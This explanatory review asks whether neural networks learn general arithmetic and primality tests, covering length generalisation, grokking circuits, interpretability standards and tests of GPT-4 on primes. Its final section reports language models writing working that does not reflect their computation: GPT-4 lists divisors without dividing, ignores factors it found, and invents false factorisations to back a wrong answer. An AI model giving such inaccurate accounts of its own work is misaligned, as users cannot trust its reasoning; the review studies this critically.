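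McLeish and colleagues trained networks on numbers of up to 20 digits, and these reached up to 99% accuracy on 100-digit sums. Networks with standard position encodings did much worse with the same training numbers, so the earlier failures were at least partly due to missing position information. With 20-digit training numbers and a highest starting value of 100, training reaches only about place 120, so the network learns nothing useful for places beyond that. For multiplication, McLeish and colleagues report near-perfect accuracy only within the training range of 15 digits.

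Later transformers have done better on multiplication when one factor is short. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) reports, in its survey of earlier results, that a 2025 network trained on products of 50-digit and 3-digit numbers was 97% accurate when the longer factor had 100 digits.

Another approach is to let the number of steps grow with the problem, as the Neural GPU does. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) reported better results on longer inputs with a transformer that repeats the same layers more often for harder problems. In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a tiny transformer on expressions with brackets nested at most two deep. Each pass evaluates the innermost brackets, and the network was 100% accurate on deeper expressions. Its position encoding is designed to track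 how deeply the brackets are nested, so part of the method was built in rather than learned.

### What a longer test can guarantee

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang et al., 2024) proves a version of the short-program conjecture for an idealised training procedure. For each length n, the procedure picks a transformer that is right on all inputs up to length n/2 and has a nearly minimal complexity penalty. If the task belongs to a suitable class, the chosen transformer is right on all inputs up to length n once n passes some threshold, which the theorem does not specify.

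*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that in general no algorithm can calculate a sufficient training length, even for transformers with two layers. The proof uses programs that count symbols and compare the counts. Such a program can accept exactly those strings whose counts solve a given equation. It differs from a program that rejects everything only if the equation has a solution in whole numbers, and no algorithm can decide this for every equation. Two programs can therefore agree on all short strings and first disagree at a length that no algorithm can calculate for every pair of programs.

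Yang and colleagues do give a bound for transformers with fixed numerical precision. Training on all strings up to a length exponential in the size of the program is enough, and in the worst case some string of exponential length is necessary. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) gives a similar exponential bound on the number of examples. These bounds are for the worst case, and particular tasks may need much less.

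The networks that succeeded on the longest inputs learned from worked steps. Papazov and colleagues trained small networks that read one cell of a grid, write a symbol and move to a neighbouring cell. Each training record listed the symbol read, the symbol written and the move made at every step of a program for schoolbook addition or multiplication, but not the program's internal state. They used 250 records for decimal addition, with numbers of at most three digits, and 10,000 for decimal multiplication, with numbers of at most five digits.

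The best networks passed every test of 5,000-digit addition and 1,000-digit multiplication. The tests included ten random pairs and every pair of numbers made of a single repeated digit, such as 999…9 + 111…1, where a carry runs through the whole sum. Adding two 5,000-digit numbers made entirely of 9s took 50,070,010 steps, and every step was correct.

Even this does not prove that a network has learned addition. Papazov and colleagues built an incorrect method for binary addition that reproduces every step of the correct method on numbers of up to three digits but stops too early on longer ones. It uses 14 internal states, compared with 11 for the correct method. They also prove that no algorithm can compute, for every pair of such step-by-step procedures, a test length that would show whether the two always agree. They extracted explicit rules from trained networks and proved those rules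 correct for all lengths. Extending this guarantee to the networks themselves requires further assumptions, which their experiments support.

Their training data also contain much more information than primality labels. A worked sum shows how to handle each carry, while the label "composite" does not include even one factor.

### A fair test for larger primes

When the inputs are larger numbers, their length is not the only thing that changes. Primes also become rarer, and composites can have larger smallest factors. The table shows what happens to a network that divides by every prime below 100 and calls everything else prime. (The percentages are estimates from the density of primes and the share of numbers that small primes divide.)

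| Size of the numbers | Share that are prime | Precision for primes | Composites wrongly called prime | Composites with no prime factor below 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below 10^6 | 7.2% | 60% | 5.2% | 0% |
| Near 10^12 | 3.6% | 30% | 8.7% | 4.6% |
| Near 10^16 | 2.7% | 23% | 9.6% | 5.5% |

The network applies the same rule perfectly at every size, but on longer numbers its precision falls by more than half and its error rate on composites nearly doubles. A researcher could easily mistake this for a failure to generalise. Using equal numbers of primes and composites would correct only for the rarity of primes, so the test must also hold fixed the share of composites that have no small prime factor.

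Zhou and colleagues' method for carries suggests a way to keep the mixture of smallest prime factors the same among composites of every size. The experimenter chooses the smallest factor first, then generates a composite of the required size with that smallest factor. A network that divides by a fixed set of primes then gets the same score at every size, unless it has trouble with longer inputs.

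Three composites illustrate what such a test can separate:

- 1,000,001 = 101 × 9,901
- 10,000,000,001 = 101 × 3,541 × 27,961
- 10,002,200,057 = 100,003 × 100,019

The numbers 1,000,001 and 10,000,000,001 are both divisible by 101 and differ mainly in length. A network that rejects numbers like the first as composite but accepts numbers like the second as prime probably has trouble with the extra digits. If it rejects both kinds but accepts numbers like 10,002,200,057, whose smallest prime factor is 100,003, it can handle the length but probably does not test for large enough factors.

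Every composite below a million has a prime factor below 1,000. Larger composites with no prime factor below 1,000 need a separate score, because a test on numbers below a million cannot include a comparable group. They matter most for a network trained on numbers below a million, where dividing by every prime below 1,000 is enough to determine whether a number is prime.

Odd multiples of 3, which depend on every digit in binary or decimal, provide a useful check on whether the network can use the longer input at all. If a network recognises them below a million but not near 10^12, its failure on harder composites says little about whether it has memorised. Training with shifted positions, as McLeish and colleagues did, would make this problem less likely. (Kakkar's test at 10^16 largely avoided it by supplying the remainders ready-made.)

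Carmichael numbers need a group of their own, because random tests miss them just as they miss long carries.

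## Looking inside the network

The tests described so far compare a network's answers with those a suspected procedure would give. Researchers can also try to work out the procedure from the network's weights and intermediate values, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. They call a part of a network that does one identifiable job a circuit. Their most complete result concerns addition modulo a prime.

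### Addition as rotation

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues first reported the delayed jump in accuracy that the paper is named after. They trained small transformers on half of the table for division modulo 97. The network fitted its training examples within 1,000 steps, got almost nothing else right until about step 100,000, and needed close to a million steps to get the rest of the table right. Each number was a separate symbol without digits, so the network could not read sizes or remainders from the encoding. Grokking did not occur on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, where the networks only memorised their training examples, even when these made up 95% of the table.

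Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how one such network adds. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113. Its roughly 226,000 parameters, at 3.6 bits each, could store the full table of sums nine times over, so counting bits could not have ruled out that the network had memorised the table.

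The network turns each number into an angle, adds the angles and picks the answer whose angle matches the sum. A twelve-hour clock works the same way. Each hour is 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 9 is at 270°. These add up to 510°, which is one full turn plus 150°, the position of 5. This is the correct answer, since 8 + 9 = 17, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 12.

The network represents each number a by the two values cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is the angle per step, and combines them with the identities

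cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

The network then uses another trigonometric identity to compute cos(w(a + b − c)) for every candidate answer c. This score is 1 when c is the right answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns.

With a single dial, the wrong answers next to the right one score almost as well, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, so the network uses several dials that turn at different speeds. The table adds a second dial to the clock, on which each hour is 150°:

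| Hours away from the right answer | Score on the 30° dial | Score on the 150° dial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −1.00 |
| 5 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| 6 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

The right answer now leads by 1.00 instead of 0.13. Nanda and colleagues' network uses five speeds, or frequencies, of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 full turns over 113 steps. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer, 16 steps away, scores 2.6.

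Nanda and colleagues found these waves throughout the weights. Because a pattern can be present without affecting the answers, they also changed the network and measured its loss, which is high when the network gives the right answer a low probability. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss sharply, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70%. They also replaced 433 of the 512 hidden units with formulas made of sines and cosines, and accuracy did not change.

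Their most severe test targeted ten directions in the hidden layer (weighted combinations of its units), two for each frequency. Keeping only these ten halved the loss. Deleting only these ten raised it from almost zero to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 of a network that gives all 113 answers the same probability.

They used similar measurements to follow training. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised and did not use the five frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400 it increasingly relied on them, although its loss on unseen sums stayed high. That loss fell only afterwards, as weight decay removed the stored answers. A held-out test would therefore have detected only memorisation for thousands of passes while the general circuit was forming. Without weight decay or some other regularisation, the networks did not grok.

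This is strong evidence that a network can learn an algorithm, because the researchers described the mechanism and showed that the answers depend on it. But the task uses only 113 numbers, each with its own symbol, so the circuit can't be tested on larger ones.

### Different algorithms with the same answers

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that networks can compute the same sums by a second method. They call the method of adding angles the Clock. It has to multiply values that depend on the two inputs, which a transformer's attention can do. When they fixed the attention so that it no longer varied with the input, the network used the second method, which they call the Pizza.

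The Pizza method averages the two points on the dial. On a twelve-hour clock, 8 + 9 and 1 + 4 both equal 5 modulo 12. The midpoint between 8 and 9 lies in the direction of 8.5, and the midpoint between 1 and 4 lies in the opposite direction, towards 2.5. In general, the midpoints of all pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify which line the midpoint is on.

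The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the dial. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. Zhong and colleagues worked modulo 59, where no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs cause the same problem. A network can compensate by using extra dials, on which those pairs are usually closer together.

Zhong and colleagues tested for this weakness by reducing the network with fixed attention to a single dial. Its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely at particular differences between the two inputs, as expected from averaging. With three dials it scored 91.4%, while a network with ordinary attention scored 100%. In the reduced network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the output scores and the Clock formula about 75%. So the two complete networks give the same answers,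 but their output scores vary in different ways.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are separate algorithms. They examined hundreds of trained networks, as well as a Clock and a Pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues. In both published networks, the inputs to the hidden units that share a frequency form a flat disc, the shape that averaging produces. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". The difference that Zhong and colleagues measured may therefore be one of degree.

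*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, an earlier paper by McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), describes all these networks as approximations of the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, a few remainders can together identify a number. For example, if one group of units narrows the answer on the clock to 2, 5, 8 or 11 and another narrows it to 1, 5 or 9, only 5 fits both. The networks use looser groups of numbers, without sharp boundaries, and need only a few frequencies. McCracken and colleagues found that the number of frequencies grows with the logarithm of the modulus.

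Both sides of this dispute agree that the networks calculate their answers. They disagree about how detailed a description to use when deciding whether two networks use different algorithms.

### Multiplication and powers

The Fermat test needs multiplication and powers modulo N. Nguyen (2026) found in *The Discrete-Log Clock* that a transformer can turn multiplication modulo a prime into addition. For example, the powers of 3 modulo 7, starting from 3^0, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3^2 and 6 is 3^3, adding the exponents gives their product as 3^5, which is 5 modulo 7. Multiplying directly gives 12, which also leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7.

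Nguyen trained a transformer on 30% of the products modulo 113. When the numbers are in their usual order, none of its 512 hidden units closely follows a single wave. When they are ordered by their exponents, 496 units do, and four frequencies stand out. One of the four separates even exponents, which belong to the squares modulo 113, from odd ones. Earlier researchers used the usual order and concluded that multiplication needs every frequency. Apparent noise inside a network is therefore weak evidence of memorisation, because the pattern may appear only when the numbers are in the right order.

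Nguyen reports no interventions like those of Nanda and colleagues, so the direct evidence is weaker. But there is a theoretical reason to expect the result. As Power and colleagues pointed out, a network that receives numbers as unrelated symbols can't distinguish multiplying non-zero numbers modulo a prime p from adding modulo p − 1, because only the names of the symbols differ. A network that learns to add by rotation should therefore learn to multiply in the same way. Nguyen found the pattern for ten primes, and for p = 113 it appeared in about 80% of training runs.

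With a composite modulus, multiplication can lose information. Modulo 15, for example, 4 × 3 and 14 × 3 both equal 12, so multiplication by 3 has no inverse. In *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on products modulo 165, which is 3 × 5 × 11. They propose that it sorts the numbers into eight classes by their greatest common divisor with 165 and uses waves within each class. This can work because each class contains a number that acts as 1 for that class. Modulo 15, the numbers that share only the factor 3 with the modulus are 3, 6, 9 and 12, and multiplying any of them by 6 leaves it unchanged.

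The evidence for this proposal is uneven. Chen and colleagues' formula explains between 71% and 99% of the variation in the output scores, depending on the class. It does worst on the largest class, the 80 numbers that share no factor with 165. The researchers call their evidence "only correlational" and leave the multiplication step in the hidden layer for future work.

The network has a separate list of trained values for each of the 165 numbers, so it can store each number's class. It can therefore sort the numbers by the factors they share with 165 without dividing by 3, 5 or 11, even though the sorting looks like trial division.

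These networks also use one fixed modulus, whereas in the Fermat test the modulus is the number being tested. *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers* comes closer because its networks receive the modulus as an input. They are trained to calculate a^b modulo c for a and b up to a million and c up to 100. Test accuracy was about 80% when small values of a and b were common in training, and 13% when a, b and c were all drawn uniformly.

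The networks learned related moduli together. Accuracy for 23, 46, 69 and 92 rose from about 20% to 100% within the same 25 rounds of training. This is probably because the answer modulo 46 follows from the answers modulo 23 and modulo 2, so a network that can work modulo 23 has little more to learn for the multiples of 23.

This suggests shared structure, but it is not evidence of repeated squaring, because the network could instead reduce a and b to remainders and look up the answer. For a given c, the answer depends only on a's remainder modulo c and, unless b is very small, on b's remainder modulo some number less than c. Excluding those small values of b, a table for all moduli up to 100 needs at most 338,350 answers, or about 2.2 million bits. A network of this design has several million parameters, so it could store this table.

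The same study searched for a circuit by replacing the values of individual attention heads with values from another prompt. The heads in the last layer were enough to preserve the accuracy, but only on prompts where a^b is smaller than c, so that the modulus makes no difference. Since c is at most 100, only 15 such powers have a and b both above 1, such as 2^2 and 9^2, and the network could have memorised them. The study also plotted the trained values for the numbers from 1 to 100 and found no clear separation between primes and composites.

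Nguyen reports a preliminary score of 100% for a^b modulo 41, again with a fixed modulus, but has not yet explained how the network computes the answer.

Nobody appears to have found a primality circuit in a trained network. For a number with 40 binary digits, the Fermat test takes 39 squarings in sequence, each modulo the number being tested. None of these studies shows a trained network doing even two such squarings in a row. A circuit for a partial rule would probably be easier to find, since it would need only a few internal values, such as one that records whether 3 divides the input.

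### Arithmetic in large language models

Language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, and researchers' accounts of how they do it seem to conflict. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues argued in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) that several models, including Llama 3 and Pythia, use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. They traced the models' answers to individual hidden units that each respond to a simple pattern, such as a number within a certain range, and raise the scores of the answers that fit it. Together these units usually single out the right answer, though none does so alone.

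Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found more regular structure, partly in the same models, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025). They report that the models represent a number by its position on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and on a straight line that tracks its size. They argue that the models add two numbers using a version of the Clock.

In the same year, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a paper by researchers at Anthropic, traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The researchers found that one path estimates the size of the answer, while a parallel path uses the stored fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. If the estimate puts the answer between 88 and 97, only 95 fits both.

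These accounts mostly describe the same thing at different levels. A circle with period 10 carries the last digit and a straight line carries the approximate size, and the two paths in Claude use these two pieces of information. McCracken and colleagues prove that a ReLU unit that follows a wave is active only for numbers near the wave's peaks. Examined alone, such a unit would look like a heuristic for recognising a certain set of numbers, even if it were part of an orderly circuit.

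The two accounts predict different errors. If the units form one circuit, the model should be about equally reliable on all sums of a given size. If they are separate heuristics, the model should fail on sums that few heuristics cover. If removing the units for one pattern reduces accuracy most on the matching sums, that result is consistent with both accounts, because units in a Clock circuit are also active for only some numbers.

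*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) cites newer evidence for a shared circuit. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 units, all in one layer, for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. The paper argues that this is a reason to trust the model on new sums, as long as the circuit still controls the answers. Researchers would have to check this separately for much longer numbers, which also require carrying.

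None of these mechanisms would help much with primes. Circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10 can reveal multiples of 2 and 5, but recognising multiples of 3 or 7 requires circles with other periods. A number's approximate size barely helps in deciding whether it is prime.

### What would count as proof

According to *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), researchers had mostly defined what counts as an interpretation case by case. The paper proposes axioms for checking interpretations and applies them to Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition. Causal abstraction, a widely used standard, requires that changes inside the network have the effects that the proposed algorithm predicts.

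Suppose a network seems to use an algorithm that tests divisibility by 2, 3 and 5, with an internal value for each divisor. A researcher runs it on 101, which is prime, and on 111, which is 3 × 37. Copying the value for 3 from the run on 111 into the run on 101 should make the network classify 101 as composite. Copying in the other direction should make it classify 111 as prime, because the algorithm doesn't test divisibility by 37. For 105, which is 3 × 5 × 7, replacing the value for 3 with the one from 101 should not change the output, because 105 is also divisible by 5. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

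Swaps can provide evidence that the network's answers alone cannot. If the network had stored "composite" as the label for 111, as other networks store false labels, it would still classify 111 as composite after the swap.

In practice, the value for 3 may be spread over many units. Researchers therefore look for a map that translates a layer's values into the algorithm's variables. They make the swap in those variables, then translate the result back into the layer's values.

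Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the test becomes meaningless if any one-to-one map is allowed, because under fairly weak assumptions every network then matches every algorithm perfectly. One assumption is that different inputs produce different values in each layer. A sufficiently complex map can then recover the input from those values and do the algorithm's calculation itself. With primes, for example, the map could contain the whole Miller–Rabin test.

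They confirmed this on untrained language models with random weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Ann and Tom met, Tom gave a book to", where the answer is Ann. The models could not do the task, but a complex enough map still gave an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100% for an algorithm that can do it.

The usual reply is to allow only linear maps, which combine a layer's values by weighted addition. Sutter and colleagues agree that this avoids the problem, but object that it assumes networks store information linearly. They cite evidence that networks store some information in other ways. Without the restriction, they see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be.

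An untrained network of the same design is a useful control even without such a principle. If a map works as well on the untrained network as on the trained one, the result is not evidence of what training has produced. Sutter and colleagues also found that simpler maps were enough for a perfect match as training continued, so the complexity of the map is somewhat informative. Their objection hardly affects the evidence on modular addition, which comes from ten directions in one layer and from what happened when Nanda and colleagues deleted them.

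Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, object that even strict criteria can leave many explanations standing. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit. Many circuits computed XOR perfectly on their own, and each had several consistent interpretations. When they started from two candidate algorithms instead, both matched the network perfectly, and each did so in several places. (XOR can be calculated as "at least one input but not both", for instance, or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first".)

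Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers may not need a unique explanation, as long as the one they have predicts what the network does and lets them control it. Researchers who want a unique one could require several kinds of evidence to agree. A task with more possible inputs gives a wrong explanation more chances to fail, because there are more pairs of inputs to use for swaps. XOR has four possible inputs and so 16 ordered pairs, while modular addition with 113 numbers has 163 million pairs. However, a larger network also has many more circuits to search, some of which may match by accident.

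Researchers often don't need a unique explanation of a network to tell whether it has learned a general primality test. If two interpretations both describe a general test, the network has learned one whichever interpretation is right. If one describes the Fermat test and the other Miller–Rabin, testing the network on Carmichael numbers can show which is wrong.

### Plus or quus

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke gave a famous example of how many rules can fit the same evidence. Someone who has never added a number as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic objects that the answer should be 5, because by "plus" the person has always meant "quus". The quus of two numbers is their sum if both are below 57, and 5 otherwise. Every earlier sum fits both rules, just as a true primality test and division by the primes up to 1,732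 agree on every number below 3,003,289.

A network's weights fix its answer to every possible input, including inputs nobody has tried. If a network divides by a list of primes, the list must be somewhere in the weights, and a researcher who found it could tell that it contains no prime above 1,732 without coming across 3,003,289. In the modular addition network, a rule like quus would need a sharp change at 57, which takes many frequencies to produce, yet that network works better with only five. A researcher could check all 12,769 sums in that task. Checking every number up to 10^12 would be slow, and checking every hundred-digit number would be impossible, so only an argument from the weights could cover every case.

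Kripke considered and rejected a similar reply, that a machine built to add settles the matter. A real machine can handle only finitely many numbers, and it can break down. Whether a particular output is a malfunction depends on what the designer meant the machine to do, so the sceptic can ask the same question about the designer.

That objection is about what makes an answer correct, not about what the network will do. A researcher could predict from the weights that the network will call 3,003,289 prime, but the weights do not determine whether this is a mistake about primes or a correct answer under a different rule. It counts as a mistake because the people who labelled the training data were labelling primes.

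## Language models asked whether a number is prime

A language model learns from text that includes lists of primes, worked examples and descriptions of primality tests. When it correctly identifies whether a number is prime, it may have recalled the answer, applied a partial rule or carried out a general test. In 2023 this uncertainty led to a public dispute about OpenAI's GPT-4.

### A test that contained only primes

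*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In the first version of the study, the models were asked whether each of 500 numbers, such as 17,077, was prime, and were told to think step by step before answering yes or no. GPT-4 was right 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Some users took the result as proof that GPT-4 had deteriorated.

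Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a program that always answered "prime" would have scored 100% and one that always answered "composite" would have scored 0%. They tested the same models on 500 composites and found that the March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime, while the June version called almost all of them composite. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. They concluded that the models' default answer had changed, not their ability to test whether a number is prime. Kapoor suggested to Scientific American that OpenAI might have included fewer primes and more composites in its later training of the model.

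Chen and colleagues then revised their study, adding 500 composites drawn at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000. They also compared the models' accuracy with and without the request for written steps:

| Model | Answer only | Asked to think step by step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 59.6% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June | 51.0% | 51.1% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 50.5% | 49.6% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 60.4% | 76.2% |

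The June version of GPT-4 did not give the steps requested and answered "composite" nearly every time, as Narayanan and Kapoor had found. The March version's score of 84% is harder to explain, because always answering "prime" would have scored only 50%. Assuming that it still answered "prime" for 97.6% of the primes, it must have answered "composite" for about 70% of the composites.

The difference comes from the composites used in each test. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes and left out any number with a factor below 30, so that a model could not answer from the last digit alone. Most composites drawn at random are much easier to identify, since 67% of those between 1,000 and 20,000 end in an even digit or 5. A program that called these numbers composite and all others prime would score 83.7% on the revised test, but it would call all of Narayanan and Kapoor's composites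 prime. Both results therefore fit a partial rule that uses only the last digit.

### Divisors listed but not checked

Chen and colleagues published eight answers from the March version of GPT-4, seven of them correct, and judged the reasoning mostly sound, with some arithmetic errors. All eight answers also fit the last-digit rule. GPT-4 correctly identified the five primes and rejected 16,450 and 9,175, which end in 0 and 5. Its one mistake was on 4,323, which ends in 3 and which it called prime, although it equals 3 × 11 × 131.

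Narayanan and Kapoor judged the reasoning more harshly. For 19,997, GPT-4 listed the 33 primes from 3 to 139, stated that none of them divides the number, and concluded that it is prime. These are the right primes for trial division, but the answer contains no divisions. Narayanan and Kapoor say that in most cases the models only pretended to do the test. They would count a written remainder for each prime as clear evidence of a real test, and a bare statement that each prime does not divide the number as a borderline case.

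Even written divisions can be misleading. In another run on 19,997, GPT-4 wrote a quotient for each of the 33 primes, and at least six had wrong decimals. For example, it gave 19,997 ÷ 23 as 869.87 instead of 869.43. These mistakes didn't affect its conclusion, because any quotient that isn't a whole number means that the prime doesn't divide 19,997.

More seriously, GPT-4's answer on 4,323 says "with a remainder" after all 17 divisions, including 4,323 ÷ 3 = 1,441 and 4,323 ÷ 11 = 393, which are both exact. GPT-4 had found two factors of the number but did not use them, so its conclusion apparently did not depend on the divisions.

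### False factors in support of a wrong answer

Chen and colleagues took their 500 primes from *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023), which studied how models defend wrong answers. When the prompt did not ask for written steps, GPT-4 answered that 374 of the 500 numbers were not prime, and ChatGPT (using GPT-3.5) made the same error on 339. The models usually began with "yes" or "no" and then gave a reason. For example, GPT-4 answered that the prime 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but that product is 9,685.

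Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4 in a new conversation whether 13 divides 9,677, and it answered no. GPT-4 rejected its own false factors in 346 of 374 cases, and ChatGPT rejected its own in 125 of 339. Zhang and colleagues explain that once the model has written "no", it continues with text that fits that answer, such as a factorisation. The factors come after the answer, so they are not evidence of how the model reached it.

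The follow-up questions lacked a control, however. Every number in the test was prime, so the correct answer was always that the proposed factor does not divide it. A model that always gave this answer would have appeared to recognise all its mistakes. To rule out that GPT-4 was doing this, the researchers would also have needed to ask about true factors.

When Zhang and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step, GPT-4's errors fell from 374 to 37 and ChatGPT's from 339 to 2. This result has the same problem because the test contained only primes, so a change in the models' default answer from "composite" to "prime" could have produced the same drop.

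The revised scores of Chen and colleagues make it possible to check this for GPT-4. Suppose that it always rejected numbers ending in an even digit or 5, and that written steps changed only how often it called the remaining numbers prime. With answers only, that share would be about 25%, as in Zhang and colleagues' test, and GPT-4 would score 58.5% on the revised test. With written steps the share would be 97.6%, and it would score 82.9%. The measured scores were 59.6% and 84.0%, so a change of default can explain nearly all of the gain. (The two studies worded their questions slightly differently, so the comparison is approximate.)

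Two years later, *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) recorded a similar false factorisation in a test of the open models Olmo-7B and Llama-70B. A question about the prime 10,463 produced the answer that it equals 103 × 101, which is actually 10,403. The study traced the error to the combination of the text fragments "104", "63" and "prime". When these fragments appeared in unrelated text, such as a line about a telephone number ending in 10463, the output again included a factor of 103. A link between fragments of text explains this behaviour better than a failed attempt at division would.

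### Three conditions that tests often mix

The 2023 versions of GPT-4 are long obsolete. Many newer models write long working before they answer, and some can run code, so a test has to specify which of these it allows. If the model must answer before writing anything else, the test measures what the network can recall or compute in one pass. Written working lets the network make many more passes and store intermediate results in the text. If the model runs code, the program does the calculation rather than the network.

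In *A Fragile Number Sense*, Rahman and Mishra (2025) gave 25 numbers of up to 54 digits to five systems, including OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and versions of Gemini and Claude, around New Year 2025. They asked for written steps but did not forbid code in this part of the test, so the results do not separate written reasoning from the use of code. o1 did best. The most common mistakes were on large primes, but size made no difference for Mersenne primes, which are primes of the form 2^p − 1.

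The systems also often called 2^27 − 1 and 2^29 − 1 prime, although both are composite. The first is divisible by 7, so a short trial division would have ruled it out. These errors suggest that the systems recognised the form of the numbers instead of testing whether they were prime. The systems may also have got some of the real primes right because those numbers are well known. *Large Language Models in Numberland* (Rahman, 2025), an earlier report on the same test, notes that some of the long primes came from Wikipedia.

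A larger benchmark controls access to tools but does not report how models did on primes. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on 18 kinds of task, one of which was primes and factorisation. Averaged over all 18 kinds, the models solved 69% of the easy tasks and 16% of the hard ones without tools. Two of the hard examples about primes, 104,729 (the 10,000th prime) and 8,191 (the Mersenne prime 2^13 − 1), are easy to find in lists of primes, though they are hard to test in one's head.

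Nobody appears to have published separate scores for each of the three conditions when current models are tested on products of two large primes or on Carmichael numbers. The best frontier models of late 2026 may do very well on such a test, but the available results come from older or smaller models and from questions that models could partly answer from memory.

### What an immediate answer can draw on

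*Convergent Evolution* (2026) provides some indirect evidence about immediate answers. It tested whether a simple classifier can read a number's remainders from a language model's internal values. For numbers up to 999,999, which the models receive in two or three pieces, the classifier read the remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly but did no better than chance modulo 7. This fits other researchers' finding that models doing arithmetic represent numbers on circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10.

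If a model does not compute a number's remainder modulo 7, it cannot use that remainder to reject multiples of 7, and its immediate answers would have to rely on easier divisors or on memory. The evidence is not conclusive, because the study read the values at only one point, in a middle layer. A model could still compute the remainder in a later layer or store it in a form that a simple classifier can't read.

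Results were better for numbers short enough to be a single token. On a scale from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect), the classifier scored 84 at predicting remainders modulo 7 for DeepSeek-V3, the largest model tested. But a model has a separate list of trained values for each single-token number and can store that number's remainders there, so this score does not show that the model divides.

Zhang and colleagues expected immediate answers to fail because a transformer cannot carry out a long sequence of steps in one pass. No theorem proves that testing primality in one pass is impossible, and a shallow network can test any fixed range of numbers by trial division. For numbers below 20,000, it would only need to divide by the 34 primes up to 139, so GPT-4's failures on these numbers reflect what it learned rather than a limit on what one pass can compute.

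### When written working is a real test

A language model that writes out its working can in principle carry out any of the general tests described at the beginning, if it has room for all the steps. For numbers near 10^12, trial division can take far too many steps to write out, but a round of Miller–Rabin needs only about 39 squarings, each followed by a division, which is long but feasible.

*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) illustrates how unreliable such working can be in a small model. The question was to find the smallest odd prime factor of 2019^8 + 1, which is 97. To check 97, one can square repeatedly, as in the Fermat test. Modulo 97, 2019 leaves 79, and three squarings give 33, 22 and 96. Adding 1 gives 97, so 97 divides the number. The study reports three answers from Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters:

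- One answer gave 97 after 1,478 tokens.
- Another rejected 97 and gave 353, which is not a factor, after 3,032 tokens.
- The last was still working modulo 43 when it reached the limit of 4,096 tokens.

The model's correct answer is weak evidence by itself, because the question comes from a 2019 American mathematics competition and the solution may have been in the training data.

To judge written working, a researcher needs to check each step. *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (2025) makes this easier by barring the model from using code and requiring it to record every prime it tries and whether that prime divides the number. A program can then find each incorrect entry and each missing divisor. Narayanan and Kapoor's standard would also require the remainders, because a model can guess "false" without doing the division.

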